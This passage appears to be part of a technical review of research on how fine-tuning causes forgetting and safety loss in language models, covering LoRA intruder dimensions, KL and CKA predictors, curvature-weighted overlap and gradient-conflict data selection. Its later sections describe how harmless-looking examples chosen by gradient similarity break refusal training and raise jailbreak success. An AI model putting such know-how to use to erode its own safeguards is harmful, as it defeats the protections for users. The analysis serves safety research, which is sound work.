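Longer training and higher learning rates could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore shrank the top intruder in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders' singular values to 30% of their trained size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking a neighbouring original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

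This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. The control is not ideal, though, because shrinking an original direction removes something the model learned in pretraining. Shrinking another part of the LoRA update by the same amount would better show whether intruders cause more forgetting than the rest of the update.

The same study found that intruders accumulate when LoRA training continues over several tasks. After six tasks, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, and forgetting was greatest at low ranks. The amount of forgetting after one round of LoRA value training, if small, may therefore poorly predict the amount after many rounds.

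The count also doesn't measure how strong each intruder is. *VeFA* (2025) finds that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that account for a large part of the update, or the reverse.

### When do intruders appear?

Xie and Alanwar, in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong a LoRA update must be before it creates an intruder. They multiply the trained update by a factor *s*, so *s* = 1 is the model as trained. The predicted critical value is

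$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the LoRA product and γ is LoRA's usual scaling factor. If $s^*$ is below 1, the trained layer should already contain an intruder.

The threshold $\bar\theta$ depends only on the original matrix. For a square matrix with *p* singular values $\sigma_i$, it simplifies to

$$\frac1{\bar\theta}=\frac1p\sum_i\frac{z_0}{z_0^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

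where $z_0$ is slightly larger than the largest singular value. Suppose *p* is 4,096, the largest singular value is 10 and $z_0$ is 10.1. If all the other singular values are close to zero, $\bar\theta$ is about 10. If they are all 8, it is only about 3.7. A new direction can thus reach the top more easily when many of the original directions are already strong.

The formula assumes that the update points in random directions relative to the original singular vectors. Across 18 LoRA adapters, it came within a factor of two of the true threshold for 82% of layers, but giving every layer its adapter's median threshold was that close for 83%. The simpler rule that an update must exceed the largest original singular value was that close for 71%, but ranked the layers slightly better (0.72 against 0.66).

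The formula was more useful for identifying which layers contained intruders after training. Its average AUC was 0.89, meaning it ranked a layer with an intruder above one without in 89% of comparisons. The formula also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In two models, it spread the update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction reached less than 1% of the threshold in a typical layer.

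Xie and Alanwar tested the role of direction by adding five artificial updates with the same overall norm to matrices from a Qwen model:

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| 16 random directions | Intruders at three times that strength |
| One direction, aligned with the top original ones | No intruders |
| Several directions, aligned with the top original ones | No intruders |
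| One direction, aligned with weaker original ones | A new large singular value, but no intruder |

So the size of an update does not determine whether it creates an intruder. But this experiment did not measure forgetting. An update along the top original directions could do considerable damage without creating any intruders, and the counting rule would not detect that damage.

A second experiment did measure forgetting. Xie and Alanwar strengthened either the layers above the predicted threshold or those below it, matching the total size of the change. A Mistral model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. Perplexity grows exponentially with the model's underlying prediction error, which increased about 3.6 times as much in the first case. For Qwen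 and Llama models, strengthening the layers above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as strengthening those below.

They then used the threshold to limit LoRA's scaling factor in each layer, calibrating one constant on an earlier training run. For the Mistral model, this cut the increase in perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, without hurting performance on the new mathematics task. For Qwen, which had few intruders, the limit made almost no difference.

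Reducing every layer's scaling factor by a similar average amount worked about as well as using individual layer thresholds, so the 62% cut is not evidence that those thresholds matter much. Halving the learning rate worked better, leaving an increase of only 1.12. The threshold is mainly useful because it can identify models for which the usual LoRA settings are too strong.

### What the original weights add

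Counting intruders can show that an update has become too strong for a matrix, which a comparison between two tasks would miss, but it can't show which capability will suffer. The count also doesn't imply that updates should stay close to the main original directions. *OPLoRA* (2025) keeps LoRA updates orthogonal to those directions and reports less forgetting than the other methods it compares. A weak orthogonal update may be harmless but become an intruder as it gets stronger.

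Whether it does harm depends on the inputs. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the exact size of the change that an update makes to a layer's outputs when the inputs stay the same:

$$\|K\,\Delta W\|_F^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|Kv_j\|^2$$

The rows of *K* are the layer's inputs on an old task, and $v_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the update's input directions and singular values. Neither the overlap between two updates nor the number of intruders includes $\|Kv_j\|$, but researchers can compute it from a small sample of old prompts.

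Even a large change in the outputs may be an improvement. Overlap suggests interference when two tasks need different outputs along the directions they share, or when the later task still has a lot to change there. It is more likely to mean transfer when the tasks need similar changes, as with the related image tasks that merged well. Researchers can distinguish these cases before training by checking the sign of the inner product between the gradients for the value data and for each capability. A comparison with the original weights can't replace this check, because it doesn't measure what either task requires.

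## Which measures predict capability loss best when compared on the same runs?

No measure has predicted capability loss best in every comparison. KL divergence from the original model was the best predictor in a small image experiment but did worse in later checks on language models. CKA with the original model ranked first in a study of CLIP, though not by a clear margin. None of these comparisons included principal angles or any other measure of subspace overlap.

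### Output change in a toy task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network and a task called ParityMNIST so they could do many training runs with little compute. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing.

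Two networks can do this task equally well and still differ greatly. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. After training to answer 0 for every even digit, it might give 0 a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each. Both versions are always right, but the KL divergence between them is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.96}+4\times0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\approx2.1$$

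This is the forward KL, which averages over the original model's outputs. The reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning on several sets of labels. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting:

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task | Forward KL | 0.96 |
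| | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| | Total variation (half the summed absolute differences) | 0.80 |
| | L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| | Spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| | L1 distance (summed absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Activations | L2 distance | 0.55 |
| | L1 distance | 0.52 |

The activation measures predicted capability loss no better than the best weight measures. The same amount of activation change came with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods, so no single curve could fit all the methods.

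The Fisher-weighted result is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on inputs from the old task, so for small updates this measure should approximate the KL divergence on the task the network was forgetting. Perhaps the updates were too large for the approximation, or the researchers used only part of the Fisher matrix. Measuring the KL divergence on the clothing pictures directly would help show which explanation is right.

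The roughly 500 runs reported per method include checkpoints saved partway through training. The 15 learning rates, two schedules and two training lengths probably make about 60 separate runs per method, so the reported margins of 0.01 to 0.02 on each R² may be too narrow.

They got better evidence by choosing labels that keep KL low. They took the original network's probabilities for the correct answers and rescaled them to add up to 1, which gives the distribution closest to the original network among those that are always correct. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that training steps with a larger KL change tended to point more towards higher error on the clothing pictures. This connects KL to the signed inner product between an update and a capability gradient.

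### The same measure in language models

For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Their table of alternative measures covers only the toy task, so it doesn't show whether KL would still be the best predictor in a language model.

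Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship between KL and the average drop on other tasks. They trained two small chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, using three methods for each. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the Pearson correlation was 0.52, equivalent to a linear R² of 0.27.

Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six pairings of model and task. The other two methods were supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Of these two, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six pairings. KL therefore distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but did not reliably predict which supervised method would forget more. Chen and colleagues estimated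 each KL from only 100 examples, which may partly explain this failure.

A fixed KL limit would not have worked across tasks either. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on the other tasks. A Qwen model trained on its own answers to knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) correlated KL with forgetting in instruction following and mathematics, for one Llama and one Qwen model that learned new facts from documents. With synthetic news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55, and the other was 0.39.

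Each correlation used only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to be above about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and none is close. The check therefore doesn't refute the KL result, but it shows that a developer comparing a handful of training methods could easily find no useful relationship.

How well KL predicts capability loss may also depend on the training method. *Evolutionary strategies* train a model by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards those that score well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy on an old task fell as KL rose under this method, but showed no association with KL under GRPO. The GRPO models hardly forgot anything, which left little for KL to predict.

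Padmanabhan and colleagues also found a simpler predictor of which skills a model would lose. For each of seven tests, they compared how much the score rose from the pretrained model to the chat model with how much it fell after ordinary fine-tuning on documents. The correlations were 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Instruction following, mathematics and coding had gained the most and generally lost the most. Noise in the chat model's score inflates the correlation because both differences use that score, but the effect is probably small because many of the gains were over 20 points.

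That finding may be relevant to safety loss, because models also learn refusals mostly after pretraining. If refusals follow the same pattern, they would be among the first behaviors lost. None of the seven tests included refusals.

### CKA, embedding drift and weight change in CLIP

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) compared several measures on the same 48 runs. The runs trained CLIP to classify satellite images or pet breeds, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, at four learning rates with three seeds each. The outcome was retention, the share of the original model's CIFAR-100 accuracy that remained after fine-tuning. CLIP can classify CIFAR-100 images without training on them by matching each image to a class name.

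Xia then repeated the comparison on 48 more runs, which used textures and traffic signs. These are the Spearman correlations with retention:

| Measure | First 48 runs | 48 held-out runs | Held-out runs, measured after the first of six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Embedding drift (1 − cosine) | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
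| Attention entropy, size of change | −0.84 | −0.73 | −0.94 |
| Attention entropy, signed change | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over an image. Xia had expected it to track forgetting, but the sign of the relationship depended on the dataset and the training method.

The advantage of CKA over embedding drift and weight change is uncertain. The first 48 runs contain only 16 different combinations of dataset, method and learning rate, and when Xia resampled these 16, the intervals did not separate the three measures. After the first epoch, weight change predicted capability loss on the held-out runs as well as CKA did.

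None of these measures needs labels, and CKA needed only about 200 images from the new task. CKA can be high by chance with so few images, so its values are more useful for ranking these runs than as absolute levels. If labelled tests of the old capability are available, using them is simpler. In the first 48 runs, accuracy on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after one epoch correlated at 0.97 with final retention.

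A high correlation across all runs also doesn't guarantee a good choice among the best ones. Xia looked at satellite-image runs within two points of the best validation accuracy. Choosing among them by CKA gave 50.1% retention and choosing by embedding drift gave 56.9%, compared with an expected 41.2% from choosing at random. On textures, choosing by weight change gave a run with 23.0% retention when 86.2% was attainable.

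The size of a weight change can rank runs incorrectly by capability loss, because its location can matter more. Training only the last of CLIP's 12 blocks at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate did, yet retention was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning.

CKA would probably rank them correctly, but partly for a trivial reason. Xia averages CKA over the blocks, and the first 11 are unchanged, so the average can't fall below 11/12, or about 0.92. It would stay at least that high even if the last block had lost everything useful.

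### Statistics of the original model

Another approach is to look for warning signs in a model before fine-tuning it. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models that varied in size, amount of training data and training settings. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code or mathematical web pages and measured the error on both the new data and text like the original training data.

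One of their statistics is effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix really uses. To compute it, we divide the singular values by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate that entropy. A matrix with *r* equal singular values has an effective rank of *r*. The toy weight update from the first section, with singular values of 6.7 and 2.2, has an effective rank of 1.75.

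Kulkarni and colleagues applied this to the output matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token, and to the final activations themselves. These are the Spearman correlations with error on the original kind of text, after fine-tuning on code:

| Statistic of the original model | Raw | Adjusted for size and amount of data | Adjusted for all training settings |
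|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, output matrix | −0.59 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Average cosine between rows, output matrix | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Isotropy (evenness of spread), output matrix | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Effective rank, activations | 0.81 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average cosine between inputs, activations | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The raw correlations look strong because the statistics and the error both depend on a model's size and training data. Adding any of the statistics to a prediction based on size, compute and amount of data raised R² by no more than about 0.01. The largest correlation in the last column, 0.27, became −0.27 when the models were trained on mathematical pages instead. For error on the new data, the best statistic raised R² by 0.07 for code and 0.03 for mathematics.

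However, when Kulkarni and colleagues used a standard scaling law to remove the effect of model size and data, the correlation for the effective rank of activations fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. The change is so small that the scaling law may have fitted these models badly.

Their results show how easily a third factor can produce a strong correlation, but they aren't direct evidence against CKA or KL, which measure how much fine-tuning changed a model.

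### Why outputs and activations may beat weight distance

Unlike output and activation measures, weight distance does not account for which inputs a weight change affects. Suppose all of a layer's inputs on the old task are multiples of (1, 0). A weight change of size 10 that acts only on the second component of the input has no effect on the old task. A change of size 0.1 that acts on the first component does affect it, even though its weight distance is 100 times smaller.

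For the final activations, Wu derives a direct link to the model's error. Let *U* be the output matrix, and suppose fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. If the final activation vector for some input moves by *e*, the scores for the next token move by *Ue*. The gradient of the error with respect to those scores is never longer than $\sqrt2$, so

$$|\text{change in error}|\le\sqrt2\,\|U\|\,\|e\|$$

where $\|U\|$ is the largest singular value of *U*. A small enough drift therefore guarantees little damage. A large drift may still be harmless if it lies in directions that hardly affect the correct answer.

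The bound applies only to the inputs used to measure drift. Wu trained a language model on seven tasks in sequence and compared three ways of storing the updates. Forgetting correlated with drift on each old task's own inputs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 in that model and 0.71 in a second, Llama-3-8B. Drift on general mathematics and code prompts was not a good substitute.

It is therefore a little odd that KL and CKA measured on the new task predict capability loss at all. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. Among runs on the same new task, change on that task may show how far training has moved the model in general. This would also explain why KL values don't carry over from one task to another.

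### Learning rate as a common cause

A higher learning rate usually moves the weights further, which also changes the activations and outputs more. The highest learning rate was over 300 times the lowest in the toy task and 33 times the lowest in Xia's study, where retention after full fine-tuning on satellite images fell from 55.0% to 3.7% over that range. Almost any measure of how much a model has changed would therefore rank such runs fairly well by capability loss.

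This is a problem for a developer who has settled on a learning rate and wants to know which of two datasets will do less harm, but not for one who only wants to spot runs with too high a learning rate. Padmanabhan and colleagues used one learning rate for all the ordinary fine-tuning variants of a given model on a given dataset, and their correlations were the least consistent, but with so few runs this could be a coincidence.

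Learning rate can't fully explain the capability loss. On satellite images, LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ kept 86.4% of CLIP's accuracy, while full fine-tuning at a tenth of that rate kept only 41.2%. CKA ranked the two correctly (0.90 and 0.80), but learning rate alone would have reversed them. In the toy task, reinforcement learning and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning all fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. Computing correlations only among runs with the same learning rate would be a much stronger test.

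### Why value training could be different

All of these runs trained models on skills, facts or image classes, not on values. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring safety loss, since their forgetting score included two safety tests, but they averaged these with capability tests.

KL on the new task may be particularly misleading for refusal training. In the parity task, a network could succeed while staying close to its original outputs, but a model that usually complies with harmful requests can't learn to refuse them without changing its outputs a lot. A result in *RL's Razor* implies that if the original model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the smallest possible reverse KL on that prompt for a model that always refuses it is $-\ln p$. This is 0.7 if the original refuses half the time and 4.6 if it refuses 1% of the time.

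A high KL on the refusal data could just mean that the training worked, because refusal training has to change the model's outputs there even if its mathematics and coding don't change at all. KL on ordinary prompts seems a more sensible measure of the alignment tax, because refusal training can succeed without changing those outputs.

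## Does overlap weighted by curvature predict safety loss?

In a small test of full fine-tuning, overlap weighted by curvature separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it did not work under LoRA. The measure comes from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, in which Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety even if its gradient starts out perpendicular to every direction that safety depends on.

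### What an update costs

Springer and colleagues start with a set of prompts and ideal responses for one aspect of safety, such as refusing harmful requests. They measure safety by the average log-probability the model gives to the ideal responses. They also assume that the model's outputs match the ideal ones exactly before fine-tuning. The safety loss is then the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on those prompts, and for a small update $\Delta$ it is approximately

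$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j\,\langle v_j,\Delta\rangle^2$$

Here *F* is the Fisher information on the safety prompts, with eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. Ordinary overlap measures leave out the $\lambda_j$, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose two layers have two weights each, and safety depends only on the first weight in each layer:

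| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along the first weight | 400 | 1 |
| Update | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Angle to the sensitive direction | 84° | 6° |
| Share of squared length along it | 1% | 99% |
| Safety loss | 2 | 0.5 |

The update to layer 1 is almost perpendicular to the sensitive direction but does four times as much damage.

The formula ignores the sign of an update, so an update and its opposite get the same value. It also treats the original model as ideal, so any change to the model's answers counts as damage, even one that makes it refuse more reliably. A high value therefore may not mean a higher attack success rate.

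If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, the expected increase in loss would be $\|\Delta\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where *n* is the number of weights and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $F$. With billions of weights and only a few large eigenvalues, this increase is tiny. Springer and colleagues want to explain why harmless fine-tuning often breaks safety anyway.

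### How a perpendicular update can bend

Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start of training, *H* the matrix of its second derivatives, and *P* the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The theory needs three conditions, which together make up the "alignment instability condition":

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The top *d* eigenvalues of *F* are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
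2. The fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning error turns the path towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The vector *Hg* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time *t*, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3)$$

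The first term stays almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the second does not. The distance moved into the subspace therefore grows as $t^2$. Since the safety loss grows with the square of that distance, it should be at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. (The published result has an extra factor of $\lambda$, but $\gamma$ already includes the curvature of *F*, and the proof ends without the extra factor.)

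For example, call the two weights in layer 1 *x* and *y*, and let the fine-tuning error be $-y-xy$. At the origin the gradient is (0, −1), so training first moves only *y*, which is harmless. But as *y* grows, increasing *x* also starts to reduce the error, so training moves *x* as well. After a short time *t*, *y* is about *t*, *x* is about $t^2/2$, and the safety loss is about $50t^4$:

| Time | Movement in *x* | Safety loss |
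|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

Doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had overlapped with the sensitive direction from the start, the loss would have grown as $t^2$, and doubling the time would have multiplied it by four. Springer and colleagues suggest that safety seems to collapse suddenly because fourth-power growth is slower at first and then catches up. That is plausible, but one simpler explanation is that a model's most likely answer switches from refusal to compliance at a threshold, so even a steady change in probabilities can look sudden when researchers count refusals.

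### Is the damage inevitable?

The February 2026 version of the paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable", but in its theory the damage follows if three conditions hold, and the third assumes that training bends towards the sensitive subspace. Whether training on a particular dataset does this is an empirical question.

A later abstract, dated 14 June 2026, is worded more carefully. It describes the three conditions as "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and concludes only that fixed first-order protection "can fail". The abstract appears in an online listing for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), apparently by mistake, since that title belongs to a paper about attacks on language models.

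Even the conditional result has a gap in its proof. The quadratic formula leaves out terms of order $\|\Delta\|^3$, which are of order $t^3$ because the update grows in proportion to *t*. For small *t*, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the omitted terms can outweigh the lower bound of $\gamma^2t^4/8$ and leave no guarantee.

The gap looks partly repairable. KL divergence can't be negative, so if the quadratic term is exactly zero along a line, the cubic term must be zero too. But other fourth-order terms, which come from the curvature of the model's outputs, could cancel the one that contains $\gamma$. It is therefore reasonable to expect fourth-power growth here, but the paper hasn't proved it in general.

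The criticism of existing defences also goes further than the theorem, which describes ordinary gradient descent with no defence. A defence that removes the sensitive component from every training step, as NSPO and OGPSA do with capability directions, stops the weights from moving within the original sensitive subspace whatever *H* is, so *x* in the example would never move. Such a defence could still fail if the weights move far enough to change the sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues accept that projections would need to track those changes. Their argument is strongest against a single check at the start of training.

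### Testing the overlap score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of rated answers to harmful questions. They treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection *R* to compress each gradient $g_i$ to 4,096 numbers. After fine-tuning, they compressed the weight update in the same way and calculated an overlap score, which amounts to an average of squared inner products:

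$$\mathrm{OS}=(R\Delta)^\top F\,(R\Delta)=\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\langle Rg_i,R\Delta\rangle^2$$

They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. Another language model then rated the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
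| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests, with compliance | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data. The dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics scored much lower. If the score were unrelated to harm, the three datasets with bad content would still have the three highest scores one time in 35.

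The selected Alpaca examples were the exception. They made both models much more harmful, but their overlap score did not clearly separate them from the benign datasets. Earlier researchers had chosen them because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This may be the most important case, because it is where a warning would have been most useful. The examples contain nothing harmful, whereas anyone who read the financial and medical datasets could have guessed that they were dangerous.

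The mathematics result is also a problem for the score. With full fine-tuning, the Qwen model trained on mathematics had a harmfulness of 3.42, closer to the models trained on bad advice than to the one trained on summaries. A low overlap score would have wrongly suggested that the mathematics training had done little damage to safety.

Some benign fine-tuning did no measurable damage. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either summaries or mathematics, although Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

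The overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA, even though the Llama scores ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions may explain this, or that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling. The second explanation is hard to accept because the score uses the finished update, which already includes any movement caused by curvature. The quadratic formula should work for any small update, whatever caused it. The missing relationship suggests instead that the LoRA updates were too large for the formula or that the estimate of *F* was poor.

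### What the test did not measure

The experiments support the idea that movement in sensitive directions is associated with safety loss. They don't test whether training starts outside those directions and then curves into them, because an update that overlapped from the first step would also get a high score. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling $\gamma$ or test the fourth-power law.

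It seems possible to measure the curvature and test the fourth-power law. The paper describes the curvature calculation as requiring too much computation, but the calculation doesn't need the whole matrix *H*. Researchers can estimate *Hg* by moving the weights slightly along *g*, recomputing the gradient and dividing the change by the step size. To test the fourth-power law, they could save the model at many points early in training and plot the KL divergence on refusals against time on log-log axes. The slope should be about 4 if the overlap develops as the path bends, and about 2 if it is there from the start.

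The evidence that few directions matter is also weaker than it looks. A matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, so at least 3,996 of its 4,096 eigenvalues are zero regardless of the data. The distribution of the other 100 is informative only when compared with the eigenvalues from another kind of data.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues used 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions to compare how concentrated the eigenvalues were for each. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science, so safety was more concentrated, although both were fairly concentrated. Part of the difference could come from the answers, since refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, and similar answers tend to have similar gradients.

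The random projection is another problem, because compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers adds noise of about 1/64, or 0.016, to the cosine between them. Cosines between vectors in weight space are often smaller than that. If they are here, the overlap score mostly measures the sizes of the update and the gradients rather than their directions. A comparison with the size of the update alone would have been a useful control.

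*MixSD* (2026) divides the curvature along an update by the curvature expected along a random direction. This ratio would help because it makes updates of different sizes comparable, and an unrelated update scores about 1. The paper applies it to capability loss, not safety loss. The ratio should accompany the quadratic formula, not replace it, because it also removes differences in overall curvature. In the two-layer example, layer 1 would score 0.02 and layer 2 would score 2, even though the damage is greater in layer 1.

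*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, reports a much stronger result for the same formula, an R² of 0.991 between the alignment loss predicted by $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ and the actual loss across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. If the actual loss was measured as a KL divergence or a change in log-probability, this mainly confirms that the updates were small enough for the approximation to hold. Predicting attack success that well would be much more surprising.

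### Flat curvature in a confident model

Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of safety to sharp curvature, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training greatly reduced the curvature, shrinking the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then increased this eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition of harm into refusal.

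The sharpening could be a result of safety loss instead of its cause, which may explain much of this pattern more simply. Suppose a model refuses with probability *p* and complies with probability 1 − *p*. The gradient of the log-probability of refusing, with respect to the log-odds, is 1 − *p*, so it contributes $(1-p)^2$ to a Fisher matrix computed from refusals. When *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this contribution rises 2,500-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.25, so the curvature increases as the model becomes less confident in refusing.

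When used for forecasting, a Fisher matrix from a well-aligned model can make large changes look much safer than they are. For the same model, the Fisher information averaged over the model's own outputs is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal probability, so it starts at 0.0099. If fine-tuning lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5, the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.10, but the true value is 0.64.

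*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) more optimistically proposes that safety behaviour lies in a distinct region of the loss landscape that fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged. Its evidence is a correlation above 0.77 between the original and fine-tuned models' responses to safety prompts. But a correlation is unaffected by a shift that is the same for every prompt, so it would be 1 even if fine-tuning lowered the log-probability of every refusal by the same amount.

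### Does gradient conflict predict safety loss?

A simpler measure, which ignores curvature, is whether a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradient on harmful data. If this kind of similarity were the main cause of safety loss, fine-tuning on examples with little of it should be safe.

Guo and colleagues tested this with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had extra safety training. They fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for low conflict. One selection method ranked examples by the cosine between their gradients and a gradient from harmful data. The other used an existing procedure for finding harmless-looking outliers that break safety. These are the attack success rates:

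| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict (cosine) | Low conflict (outlier method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples by cosine reduced attack success by 9 to 29 points, but attack success still exceeded 52% in every case. The outlier method did worse than random selection for the last model. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only two random seeds, and Cao and colleagues saw attack success vary by 25 points between seeds.

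Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how much safety a model loses, but that a model can lose safety without it. This is reasonable for their training settings, which were harsh. The same 100 random examples lowered the ordinary chat model's score on a knowledge exam from 68.6 to 55.0. When they trained that model with LoRA, attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples.

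Gentler training seems to make the choice of examples more important. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 100 harmless examples chosen for gradients close to those of harmful data raised attack success above 70%, while 100 random examples raised it only to 13%. One explanation is that first-order effects grow in proportion to the size of an update, while second-order effects grow with its square, so a large enough update could do damage through curvature even if its examples had no conflict. The models and tests also differed, so this is only a guess.

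Reddy and colleagues found gradient similarity useful at a much larger scale. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open dataset for training chat models, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. Removing the highest-scoring 20% reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and largely preserved capabilities. This method also worked better than filtering with a language model that read the examples.

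They left out a curvature correction from the method they adapted, arguing that they needed only to rank examples. But weighting directions by curvature can change a ranking as well as the scores, so their success shows that plain similarity can be useful, not that curvature is irrelevant. The correction also uses a different curvature from the overlap score. It uses the inverse curvature of the training error, because training moves further in directions where that error is flat, while the overlap score uses the curvature of safety, because movement does more damage in directions where safety is sharply curved.

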